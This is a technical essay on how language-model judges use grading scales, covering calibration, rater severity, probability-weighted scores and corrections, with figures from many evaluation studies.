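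On the plain 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave the full 5.0 in 78.9% of 2,284 gradings. Dividing 1 by the probability that two randomly chosen verdicts match gives an estimate of how many levels a judge effectively uses. By this measure, a yes-or-no scale that splits answers evenly has two effective levels. Two of GPT-5-mini's verdicts are both 5.0 with probability 0.789², or 0.62, so its scale had at most 1.6 effective levels. Most of the answers were probably good, and the judge may have been right to give so many fives, but the scores would be of little use for choosing among those answers.

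Language models also concentrate their scores on a few values of a hundred-point scale. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) collected 64,000 scores that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 gave to summaries on a scale of 1 to 100. Most scores were between 70 and 100, with peaks at round numbers such as 90 and 95, and almost none were below 60. *CBEval* (2024) found that model grades for 1,000 student essays clustered on multiples of five, with 65 the most common. A judge that gave only multiples of five from 70 to 100 would be using just seven different scores.

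The scores a judge gives most often depend on the model and the task. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two GPT-OSS models used most of a 1–10 scale for solutions to research-level mathematics problems, while two Qwen3 models gave nearly everything a score close to 10. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges' scores instead clustered towards the middle of the scale, and *MAGIC* (2025) found the same when Gemma 3 12B graded essays, while human graders used the full range. A judge can also skip an intermediate level, as Gemini-3-Flash did with "somewhat satisfied" on CHARM-100.

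*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) tested whether these habits come from the numbers themselves by asking five small open models for random numbers within the range of a scale. It measured how far each model was from producing every number equally often, then adjusted the model's scores to compensate. When the request for random numbers included the judging task, the adjustment raised the rank correlation between Llama 3.1 8B's scores and human ratings of sentence similarity from 0.07 to 0.47. It barely changed the correlation for Qwen2.5 14B, which was already 0.82, and it didn't help much with ratings of how helpful chatbot replies were. Bias toward certain numbers therefore explains only part of the clustering in some weak judges.

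Clustering produces ties and makes small random errors matter more. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges score each response ten times and found that at least one score in five differed from the most common one. When most responses score 8 or 9, a random change of one point can reverse the order of two of them.

### Describing the levels

The simplest description of a scale specifies what earns the top score. Kim and colleagues added an instruction for the judge to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent answer. The table shows what share of scores on the 6.2–7.2 range differed from the 0–5 score by more than 10 points out of 100.

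| Instruction | MATH-500 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range only | 64.8% | 93.7% | 97.1% |
| List of permitted scores | 25.4% | 81.1% | 93.7% |
| What earns the maximum | 3.2% | 28.6% | 71.6% |

Describing what the top score meant helped more than listing the permitted scores. The description also worked far better for mathematics than for open-ended requests, probably because "fully correct" is a clear standard for full marks, while the judge must decide for itself what counts as "excellent". The MT-Bench prompt of Li and colleagues has the same weakness, since it divides its 0–5 scale into bands from "Poor" to "Excellent" without describing the answers that belong in each.

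Changing a rubric's presentation seems to matter less than changing its content. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reordered and relabelled the levels, and most judges' score distributions changed little. But showing the judge a reference answer with a score attached had a substantial effect.

#### Search results on two to eleven levels

Search engine researchers have long used graded scales to judge how relevant a document is to a query. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) reports that the TREC evaluations, a long-running series of tests of search systems, use levels from 0 to 3. It also warns that graded levels require more detailed guidelines because assessors disagree about them.

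*Likert or Not* (Godfrey, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested scales of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 levels, with a written description of every level. GPT-4o graded up to 100 documents per query, each in a separate call, and the researchers sorted the documents by score. They measured the resulting order with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results. This is a much fairer comparison than collapsing three-level verdicts afterwards, because NDCG@10 works the same way for any number of levels and the judge had only the stated options from the start.

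| Levels | Average over ten datasets | Covid (medical literature) | Touché (arguments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.527 | 0.776 | 0.427 |
| 3 | 0.558 | 0.814 | 0.417 |
| 5 | 0.568 | 0.820 | 0.400 |
| 7 | 0.574 | 0.851 | 0.387 |
| 11 | 0.571 | 0.849 | 0.359 |

Adding a third level improved the ranking on nine of the ten datasets and accounts for about two thirds of the gain from two levels to seven. Going from seven levels to eleven did not improve the ranking further on average. The averages were calculated from the published results for each dataset. This pattern fits the diminishing returns that measurement theory predicts and suggests that GPT-4o could make use of at least a few levels beyond two.

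The exception was Touché, where the judge's results got worse with every added level. Godfrey and colleagues suspect that their general description of relevance didn't suit a dataset about finding good arguments. If so, more levels made the judge better at sorting by a quality other than the one the dataset tests.

The wording may also explain why the longest scale brought no further gain. On the eleven-level scale, a 7 "covers several key aspects of the query" and a 6 "addresses some important aspects". Few people could tell these apart reliably. The scale still did better than an earlier 0–10 prompt that had no descriptions. However, the earlier study used a different version of GPT-4, so the descriptions may not be the reason for the improvement.

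These results are good evidence for using at least three levels when a criterion covers a broad quality and the scores must rank many candidates. They are weaker evidence for doing so when the criterion is narrow and factual, such as "states the correct dose".

### Proofs graded from 0 to 7

Mathematical olympiads usually mark proofs from 0 to 7, with points for partial progress. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts use this scale to grade 435 proofs that language models wrote for 145 competition problems. Each problem has its own marking scheme, which defines the levels by what the proof contains. For one problem about the roots of a polynomial, a proof earns 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a counting argument, 2 for finding two consecutive zero coefficients, and 2 for proving that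 this rules out distinct real roots. The scheme also caps the total at 3 points if the proof stops after the counting argument and at 5 if its final step is flawed.

Removing the scheme shows how much a judge relies on it. The table gives the average error in points against the experts' grades.

| Judge | No extra material | Reference solution only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
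| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Giving DeepSeek-R1 a correct solution to compare with hardly changed its grading error, while giving it the marking scheme cut the error by more than half. Without either, every judge was too generous, by about 0.9 points for o3 and 2.6 for DeepSeek-R1. The experts graded with the same schemes, so part of the improvement comes from giving the judge the standard the experts used.

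Ma and colleagues then used a graded judge to choose the best of 16 proofs for each problem. Its choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for choices based on human grades and 2.48 for a binary judge that only marked proofs correct or incorrect. A binary judge can't choose among proofs it marks incorrect, even if one is nearly complete. But the graded judge also had reference solutions, marking schemes and several runs to average, and the binary judge was a naive baseline, so the scale alone can't explain the whole gap between them.

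#### Recent judges and subtle errors

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made the task harder in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* by inserting subtle errors into correct solutions. Two experts graded the resulting 48 proofs. Their marks were identical in 58% of cases and within one point in 85%, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.76. Models using standard grading methods had a kappa below 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and at most 0.53 without them.

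Judges given the same materials still used the scale differently. In single runs with one of the prompts, Kimi-K2.5 graded 2.24 points too high on average and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0.69 points too low. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, agreed with the experts more closely without the extra materials, because when they had them they failed to follow the reference solution and made things up.

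Ospanov and colleagues also tried having the judge write a defence of every grade from 0 to 7. The judge then repeatedly rates how fair these defences are, making more calls for the promising ones. Compared with a majority vote over 16 ordinary gradings with the ProofGrader prompt, this method raised kappa from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B. Kappa for DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 0.66. These gains are rough estimates because the 48 proofs cover only six problems.

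A newer version of a judge may also use the levels differently from an older one. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) compares two versions of Gemini on the same proofs and rubrics. Version 2.5 graded 0.34 points higher on average than version 3.1. It gave partial credit to work that 3.1 marked as zero, and it withheld full marks more often. Version 3.1, which used the middle levels less, was closer to the human grades.

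Deciding whether a proof is correct is probably easier than deciding how much credit it deserves. The human judges in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) labelled proofs only as correct or incorrect, and marked less than 3% as uncertain. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the best cheap open-weight models matched frontier models on pass/fail agreement at 1% to 10% of the cost.

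Marking schemes cannot settle every case in advance. A proof may take a route the scheme doesn't cover, so the grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) tells the judge to treat the scheme as guidance and accept other valid arguments. Words such as "minor" also leave room for disagreement. In a university proof course described in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants chose the same quality level for a solution 87% of the time, while the model matched the graduate assistants 67% of the time. The model often found the same mistake as the assistants but chose a lower level, likely because the rubric let the grader decide whether an error was "major" or "minor".

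## Calibration: strict judges, lenient judges and how sure they are

Researchers use "calibration" for two properties of a judge. The first is how closely its thresholds match those of human graders. A judge with higher thresholds is *severe*, and one with lower thresholds is *lenient*. The second is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. If a judge is well calibrated in this sense, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right.

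A judge can give accurate probabilities without passing the right number of replies, and vice versa. Suppose a judge with accurate probabilities marks a criterion as met only when it assigns a probability of at least 90%. If it assigns 80% to each of 100 replies, about 80 of them meet the criterion, but the judge passes none. Another judge might pass as many replies as the experts do but report 100% confidence every time, although a quarter of its verdicts are wrong.

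### Severe and lenient judges

The *many-facet Rasch model* adds severity to Masters's partial credit model as an extra term:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=k)}{P(Y=k-1)}=\theta-\alpha_j-\delta_i-\tau_k$$

As before, $\theta$ is the quality of the reply. The severity of judge $j$ is $\alpha_j$, the difficulty of criterion $i$ is $\delta_i$, and $\tau_k$ is the position of the step from level $k-1$ to level $k$. In the earlier three-level example, with steps at −0.8 and 0.8 and $\delta_i=0$, a judge of severity 0 gives the average reply a mean score of 0.50. For a judge of severity 1, the probabilities of "none", "partial" and "full" are 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07, so the mean score for the same reply is 0.28. At severity −1 it is 0.72.

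Real judges can differ greatly in how strict they are. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance, then had twelve language models grade 977 practice essays three times each. The essays were for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Compared with the human scores, Llama 3.3 70B was 30 points too generous on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 189 points too harsh, a spread of 219 points. Yet all twelve judges had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, so a developer choosing a judge by correlation would hardly have noticed the difference in strictness.

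The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody knows how strict those graders were. This affects estimates of how far each judge is from the correct score, but not the 219-point gap between the judges. On English essays that two trained raters both scored, the raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale. The strictest and most lenient of the eleven judges differed by 15% to 33%, though the gap between the extremes of eleven judges would be larger than the gap between two raters in any case.

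Grading each essay several times doesn't correct severity, because the average converges to the judge's own standard. The form of the rubric can also change severity. When the judges gave the Brazilian essays one overall score instead of five subscores, their severity shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores.

#### Does the scale determine the direction of error?

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that a judge can be lenient on binary criteria but strict on ordinal ones. The finding mainly concerns Jev, a commercial *decision model*, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. On the two sets of yes-or-no criteria, Jev passed 66.5% of items on the chemistry answers, compared with 59.5% in the human labels, and 59.9% on the health replies, compared with 53.7% for physicians. On ordinal criteria, it graded 0.18 to 1.25 levels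 lower than the raters on six of seven datasets.

The three language models in the comparison were also too strict on those six datasets, but they were not consistently strict or lenient on the binary ones. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 13.8 percentage points fewer health items than the physicians and 2.2 points more chemistry items than the teaching assistants. Gemini 3.8 Flash was 6.8 points too strict on the chemistry answers and almost exactly right on the health replies. Jev's tendency to grade binary items leniently was therefore not shared by all the judges.

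The paper also warns that the change of form may not have caused Jev's reversal, because the subject, the source of the labels and Jev's instructions changed too. Results from two criteria, both yes-or-no and applied to the same chatbot replies, support this warning, because the judges erred in opposite directions on them. Every judge passed too many replies as understandable and too few as making good use of a supplied fact. Jev passed 90% of replies on the first criterion, compared with the raters' 68%, and 38% on the second, compared with their 58%.

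The largest shift was on essays by English learners, graded from 1 to 5. Jev matched the human label on 13.4% of grades. Adding one level to every grade raised this to 50.4%, close to the 51.4% at which the two human raters matched each other. Jev had put the essays in a reasonable order but graded them too low. Part of the gap may be because the raters had been trained to score English learners in grades 8 to 12, while the judges were given only a rubric that called level 5 "native-like". Rounding the human averages up added another 0.23 levels.

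### Confidence and the Brier score

The *Brier score* measures how well a judge's probabilities match the outcomes:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the judge gives that criterion $i$ is met, and $y_i$ is 1 if the criterion is met and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a judge calls five criteria "met" and is right about four. If it gave each a probability of 0.8, its Brier score would be (4 × 0.04 + 0.64)/5, or 0.16. If it gave each a probability of 1, its score would be 0.20. A probability of 0.5 for every criterion would give 0.25.

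The first judge is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't show which of its five verdicts is wrong. A judge that gave 1.0 to the four met criteria and 0.2 to the other would score 0.008. As *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) explains, the Brier score penalises both unjustified confidence and failure to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. *Expected calibration error* measures only unjustified confidence. It sorts the predictions into bins by probability and averages the gaps between the stated probability and the observed rate in each bin.

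*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.153 for Jev when it checked whether claims were supported. Always answering one half would score 0.25, and lower is better. However, Jev's probabilities near the bottom of the range were too low. Of the claims it gave about a 5% chance of being supported, 29% were supported.

Jev did better on the binary rubric criteria, with an expected calibration error of 0.06 to 0.10. It was wrong almost half the time when its probability was close to one half, and less than 10% of the time when its probability was below 0.1 or above 0.9. These figures treat the human label as the truth, so a strict judge can look overconfident. It may be right that a reply fails the judge's own standard and still be counted as wrong by the experts' standard.

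High confidence is also a poor guide to correctness when several judges make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined the three language models' verdicts on Jev's 84 most confident errors on the ordinal datasets. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if errors were independent.

### Two verdicts worth 0.5

As in the earlier drug examples, a verdict of 0.5 can mean that the response has half of the required content (two side effects but no advice about a doctor) or that the judge can't tell whether the content is right (hair loss and ringing in the ears). Either way, the response earns 1.5 of the criterion's 3 points.

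If the reply also gives the right dose and never asks about other medicines, it scores 0.65 in both cases. That score is right for the half-complete reply under the half-credit convention. The other reply should score either 0.50 or 0.80, but the judge can't determine which. With a pass mark of 0.70, the half-complete reply should fail, and the other has an even chance of deserving a pass.

The difference mostly disappears when a tester averages over many replies. If the judge's probabilities are accurate and its doubts concern different facts, the cases that deserved 1 balance the cases that deserved 0. For a single reply, more criteria help only if the doubts are independent. Suppose a judge gives each of 20 equally weighted criteria a 50% chance of being met, so the score is 0.50. If the doubts are independent, the reply has about a 6% chance of meeting at least 14 criteria. If all 20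 depend on which drug the patient takes, the reply meets either all of them or none, and the chance is 50%.

A judge on a ternary scale can distinguish the two replies by reporting a probability for each level. It would put all its probability on "partial" for the half-complete reply, and split it evenly between "none" and "full" for the doubtful one. A binary judge can report only one probability. Under HealthBench's all-or-nothing rule, that probability should be near 0 for the half-complete reply, but if the rubric doesn't state the rule, the judge may return 0.5 for both replies.

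### The probability-weighted score

Instead of taking the judge's most likely level, a tester can average over all of them:

$$s=\sum_k p_k v_k$$

where $v_k$ is the value of level $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability the judge gives it. On a binary scale this is just the probability of "met". If the judge gives "met" 0.7 and "not met" 0.3, the score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The criterion now has a graded score although its scale has two levels.

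Here are two replies on a five-level scale:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely level | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 4 | 3.63 |
| Reply B | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.26 |

For reply A, the sum is 0.02 + 0.16 + 0.90 + 1.80 + 0.75 = 3.63, or 0.66 after rescaling to a range of 0 to 1. Both replies would get a 4 from a judge that reports only its most likely level, but the weighted score is higher for B. The weighted score treats the steps between levels as equal, and it is the same for a judge that puts all its probability on 3 as for one that splits it evenly between 1 and 5.

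The probability-weighted score goes back to G-Eval, a 2023 system for grading generated text with GPT-4. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) later compared it directly with the most likely score, using four judges and pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. The weighted score matched the human choice more often than the most likely score did in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset. When GPT-4o scored each response separately from 1 to 9 without writing out its reasoning, switching to the weighted score raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0%. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

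Much of the gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and Llama's on 35%. Within those ties, the weighted score was right 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. Using 99 levels instead of nine did not reduce GPT-4o's ties, which occurred on 20% of the pairs.

Writing out reasoning before the score often made the weighted score less useful, because the judge then concentrated its probabilities on one level. For GPT-4o, the reasoning reduced the average spread of the probabilities from 10% of the scale to 4%. Leaving the reasoning out gave better results in 30 of the 40 comparisons that used weighted scores.

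Later work mostly supports this. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that probability-weighted scores usually beat the most likely score, though the best numeric range varied with the judge and dataset. Combining the score distributions of several judges, with each judge's weight varying by item, raised the rank correlation by an average of 0.039 over the best single judge, with gains in 12 of 16 tests.

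The benefit can disappear if the tester needs the final score to be a whole level. On one set of chatbot replies graded on three levels, Jev's most likely level matched the human level 56.2% of the time, and its weighted score, rounded to a level, matched 55.4% of the time. Giving Jev each level's description separately made much more difference than the choice between these two methods, raising the match rates to 64.6% and 66.7% respectively.

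### Obtaining the probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word or number, so a developer can in principle read off the probability of each verdict. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) point out in *VERDI* that many commercial models don't provide these probabilities. When judges return a structured record, as most rubric judges do, the probabilities tend to exceed 0.999 and are not very informative. With three Qwen3.5 models, confidence was higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones.

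Asking the judge to state a probability can work better than computing one from the next word. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge compared 490 pairs of answers. Its stated probabilities were off by 0.12 on average across the bins, while the computed ones were off by 0.27. The highest stated probabilities were still too high, averaging 0.88 when the success rate was 0.76.

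A third option is to run the judge repeatedly and count how often it gives the same verdict. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had Qwen 2.5 72B grade short science answers from school students ten times each and kept a grade only if enough runs agreed.

| Labels | Agreement required | Answers graded | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 98.2% | 77.4% |
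| 2 | 95% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| 5 | 55% | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| 5 | 95% | 54.0% | 64.1% |

With ten runs, 95% agreement means that all ten gave the same label. A fifth of these unanimous verdicts were wrong when there were two labels, and over a third were wrong when there were five. Agreement among runs of one model is therefore a very poorly calibrated estimate of the probability that the verdict is right.

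Disagreement between runs was still a useful warning, particularly with two labels. From the published figures, the grades that dropped out under the stricter rule had been right about 52% of the time with two labels and 53% with five. With two labels, the rule removed verdicts that were little better than coin flips and kept ones that were right 81% of the time. With five, it removed two fifths of all answers for a much smaller difference in quality. This isn't a clean test of partial credit, because the five labels include "contradictory" and "irrelevant", which are kinds of error, not amounts of credit. (Qwen was lenient overall, and often marked irrelevant answers as partially correct.)

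### Methods of correction

All the common remedies use some human-graded answers. What they can correct depends on whether the judge returns only a yes or no, a probability, or a graded score.

#### Graded examples in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to show the judge several graded answers. This works on any scale, but it may leave the judge's confidence poorly calibrated. In *CORDIAL*, Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026) had small open models predict star ratings from product reviews and sentiment from transcripts. The main model was right on 66% to 75% of the reviews, but such models put over 90% of their probability on one answer on average. Giving the main model 20 to 100 labelled texts as examples made it about as accurate as using those labels to correct its output afterwards, but its probabilities were much worse, with a *log loss* (which penalises confident errors heavily) 2.3 to 3.3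 times as high.

#### Fitted shifts and thresholds

A developer can also adjust the judge's output instead of changing the prompt. *CORDIAL* fits five numbers, including a shift up or down the scale, a stretch for judges that use too little of the scale, and an adjustment for overconfidence. It had the lowest log loss of nine methods in 76 of 80 tests with 5 to 100 labels. The shift is essential for a severe judge. If a judge puts nearly all its probability on three stars for a four-star review, lowering its confidence spreads that probability across the other ratings rather than moving it up to four.

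Sunkavalli tested simpler corrections on the Brazilian essays. The judges' typical error was 191 points before correction. Adding each judge's average shortfall to its scores reduced the error to 167 points with 10 human-graded essays and 160 with 100. Rescaling the scores as well reduced it to 154, but this further gain was too small to be sure of. The remaining error comes from disagreement about particular essays, which no shift can remove. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheap judges wrongly failed 56% of all the essays before the shift. After the shift, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

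*Quantile matching* uses the whole distribution instead. If people give the top grade to 20% of answers, the 20% that the judge scored highest get it too. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) ranked a version of this first overall among the corrections they compared. On the Brazilian essays, a similar method had a typical error of 178 points, which was worse than a plain shift. This may be partly because matching the human distribution doesn't guarantee the right grade for each essay.

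Moving the cut-off for "met" makes a binary judge that gives probabilities stricter or more lenient. This isn't possible with a judge that returns only "met" or "not met". The new cut-off also has to work on answers that weren't used to fit it. For Jev on the chemistry answers, the best cut-off on the training data was 0.58, but on the test answers it gave 78.9% accuracy, compared with 80.1% for the default of 0.5.

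#### Correcting a pass rate

Bare yes-or-no verdicts do allow a correction of the average. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the judge's *sensitivity* $q_1$, the share of truly met criteria that it passes, and its *specificity* $q_0$, the share of unmet ones that it fails. If the judge passes a share $\hat p$, the standard estimate of the true share is

$$\hat\pi=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

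If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95 passes 44% of criteria, the implied true rate is 0.39/0.65, or 60%. This correction doesn't change individual verdicts, so it can't show a developer which replies the judge wrongly failed. It is also unreliable when the judge is very strict. For GPT-5's verdicts on the untrained model's research plans in the study by Goel and colleagues, the denominator is only 0.20, so a one-point error in the judge's pass rate becomes a five-point error in the estimate.

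#### Models of rater severity

The many-facet Rasch model estimates each judge's severity and each criterion's difficulty together. It works with binary verdicts, which have a single threshold per criterion, as long as the judges grade overlapping sets of replies. Graded verdicts also show whether a judge avoids particular levels. The model only compares judges with one another unless the data include human grades, so Sunkavalli entered the human score as a rater with a severity of zero. A single severity per judge also cannot represent a judge that is harsh on good essays and generous to weak ones. On the English essays, the audit found that pattern in two of four sets and the opposite in one.

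| Method | Bare yes or no | Yes or no with a probability | Graded verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Average only | Average only | Average only, after merging to two levels |
| Fitted cut-off | No | Yes | Yes, one per threshold |
| Shift, stretch or quantile matching | No | Yes, applied to the probability | Yes |
| Rater severity model | Yes, with overlapping judges | Yes, using the verdicts | Yes, and it shows how each level is used |

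Any of these corrections can go out of date when the judge changes. In the audit, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points. Regrading the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have been enough to detect four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli studied, but detecting the smallest, a 19-point change, would have required about 100 essays.

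## Many yes-or-no criteria compared with one graded criterion

A rubric author can avoid graded verdicts by replacing one graded criterion with several narrow yes-or-no criteria, which still add up to a graded score. Splitting a criterion this way can remove ambiguity, as the examples of "partially met" verdicts showed. Its supporters also expect it to make scores finer and more reliable.

Single overall ratings often fail to separate answers. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge rated each response in a pair separately on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave the response that GPT-4 preferred a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and an equal or higher score in 92.6%, so about 42% of the pairs tied. Ten equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allow eleven different totals, but they improve on a single overall rating only if they cover what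 makes an answer good and the judge's errors on them tend to cancel out.

### The side-effects criterion written both ways

A graded version of the side-effects criterion might be "prepares the patient to deal with side effects", scored from 0 to 4. The table splits this criterion into four yes-or-no criteria and applies them to two replies. The first is the familiar reply that only names nausea and dizziness. The second names both, suggests taking the tablets with food, and tells the patient to call a doctor if either symptom lasts more than two days, but also says that side effects mean the drug is working, so there is no need to bother anyone about them.

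| Criterion | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Names two side effects | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to ease at least one of them | No | Yes |
| Says which symptoms call for a doctor | No | Yes |
| Says how soon to call | No | Yes |
| **Share met** | **0.25** | **1.00** |

The split version makes the first reply's score easy to check. The judge can quote the sentence that names the side effects, and anyone who doubts the other three verdicts can search the reply for the missing advice. A graded score of 1 out of 4 could reflect the same omissions, or the judge could have marked the reply down for its tone.

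The second reply gets full marks although its last sentence undoes the advice before it. A judge with the graded criterion could give it a 1, because they have to consider what the patient would do after reading the whole reply. The rubric writer could add a criterion against discouraging patients from seeking help, but only after thinking of this failure. The same problem arises with any quality that depends on how the parts fit together, such as whether an essay's evidence supports its thesis.

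A list can also penalize one omission twice. A reply that never mentions a doctor fails both the third and fourth criteria, so it loses half the marks for what may be a single oversight. The author can correct this by giving those two criteria less weight.

### How much noise averaging removes

Suppose a judge gets each yes-or-no verdict wrong with probability 0.15. The variance of one verdict is then 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, so the standard deviation is 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the judge grades ten equally weighted criteria and its errors are independent, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.36/√10, or 0.11.

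Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula for unequal weights. If each verdict has noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the total score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(S)=\frac{\sigma^2}{M_{\text{eff}}},\qquad M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

where $M_{\text{eff}}$ is the *effective number of criteria*. It equals the actual number when all weights are equal and is smaller otherwise. The drug rubric, with weights of 5, 3 and 2, has an effective number of 100/38, or 2.6. A rubric with one 10-point criterion and nine 1-point criteria has an effective number of only 3.3, so its noise is 0.20 instead of 0.11.

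Errors on the same reply are rarely independent, however, because a single confusion about the drug can affect several verdicts. If every pair of errors has correlation $r$, the variance becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(S)=\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{M_{\text{eff}}}\right)$$

The table applies this to equally weighted criteria.

| Number of criteria | Noise with independent errors | Noise with errors correlated at 0.3 |
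|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

If the errors on different criteria have a correlation of 0.3, a score based on ten criteria is twice as noisy as it would be with independent errors, and adding more criteria can't reduce the noise below 0.20. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that averaging doesn't remove correlated errors. Their judge scores the whole list in one response, which probably makes shared errors more common.

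Their formula also assumes that errors average zero, which yes-or-no verdicts can't satisfy. A judge's error can only lower the score on a criterion that the reply meets and raise it on one that the reply misses. With a 15% error rate in both directions, a perfect reply scores 0.85 on average and one that meets no criteria scores 0.15. Replies still rank in the same order on average, but a pass mark of 0.90 would fail most perfect replies on a long rubric.

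The 0.36 is also the noise of a single *yes-or-no* verdict, so it isn't a fair estimate of the noise of a graded one. A graded judge often misses by just one level. If a judge with five levels is right half the time and one level off the other half, its typical error is 0.18, which is worse than ten independent yes-or-no verdicts but better than ten correlated ones. Real graded judges can do worse. For example, Gemini-3-Flash had a typical error of at least 0.26 on the four-level naturalness ratings in CHARM-100. So whether splitting reduces noise depends mostly on how independent the judge's errors are across criteria.

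### Overall ratings and yes-or-no questions on the same answers

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, used InfoBench, a dataset that tests whether models follow instructions. The dataset includes grades from three experts, who graded five models' responses to each of 50 instructions, once with an overall rating from 1 to 5 and once by answering yes-or-no questions about the individual requirements. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B then graded the same responses both ways.

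The table uses Kendall's tau to show how well each judge agreed with the experts when both used the same type of grading. Tau is 1 when two graders order every pair of items the same way and about 0 when their orders are unrelated.

| Grading method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, no examples | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Overall rating, three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Yes-or-no questions, one call each | 0.464 | 0.445 |
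| Yes-or-no questions, one call each, with examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |
| Yes-or-no questions, all in one call | 0.167 | 0.166 |

The overall ratings have the highest agreement for both judges, but Huynh and colleagues did not test whether the ratings' lead over the yes-or-no questions is statistically significant. Their tests compare versions of the same method. Asking each question in a separate call was significantly better than asking them all at once. Adding examples made no significant difference to the overall ratings, or to the yes-or-no questions when each had its own call.

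The comparison between the two types of grading may also be unfair. The paper's discussion describes the yes-or-no result as a comparison of the share of "yes" answers, but the caption of its results table suggests a comparison of individual ratings. If the judge's finely graded probabilities were compared with single yes-or-no labels, ties among the labels would keep tau below about 0.71 even for a perfect judge.

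Comparing both methods against a single target avoids this problem. GPT-4o's overall rating correlates with the experts' overall rating at a tau of 0.536, and its share of "yes" answers correlates at 0.474. For Llama, the figures are 0.470 and 0.421. The list does no better than the overall rating for either model, although this target naturally favors overall ratings and there is again no significance test.

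The experts' two sets of grades agreed only moderately, with a tau of about 0.54, so the same people ordered the responses differently depending on how they graded them. One likely reason, which Huynh and colleagues suggest, is that the share of "yes" answers counts every requirement equally, while an expert giving an overall rating can treat some as more important.

The drop from 0.46 to 0.17 when GPT-4o answered all the questions in one call illustrates correlated errors. In the single call, the judges' probabilities were heavily skewed towards "yes", whereas with separate calls their answers were distributed more like the experts'. Answers to a long list of questions in one prompt may therefore provide much less independent evidence than the number of questions suggests.

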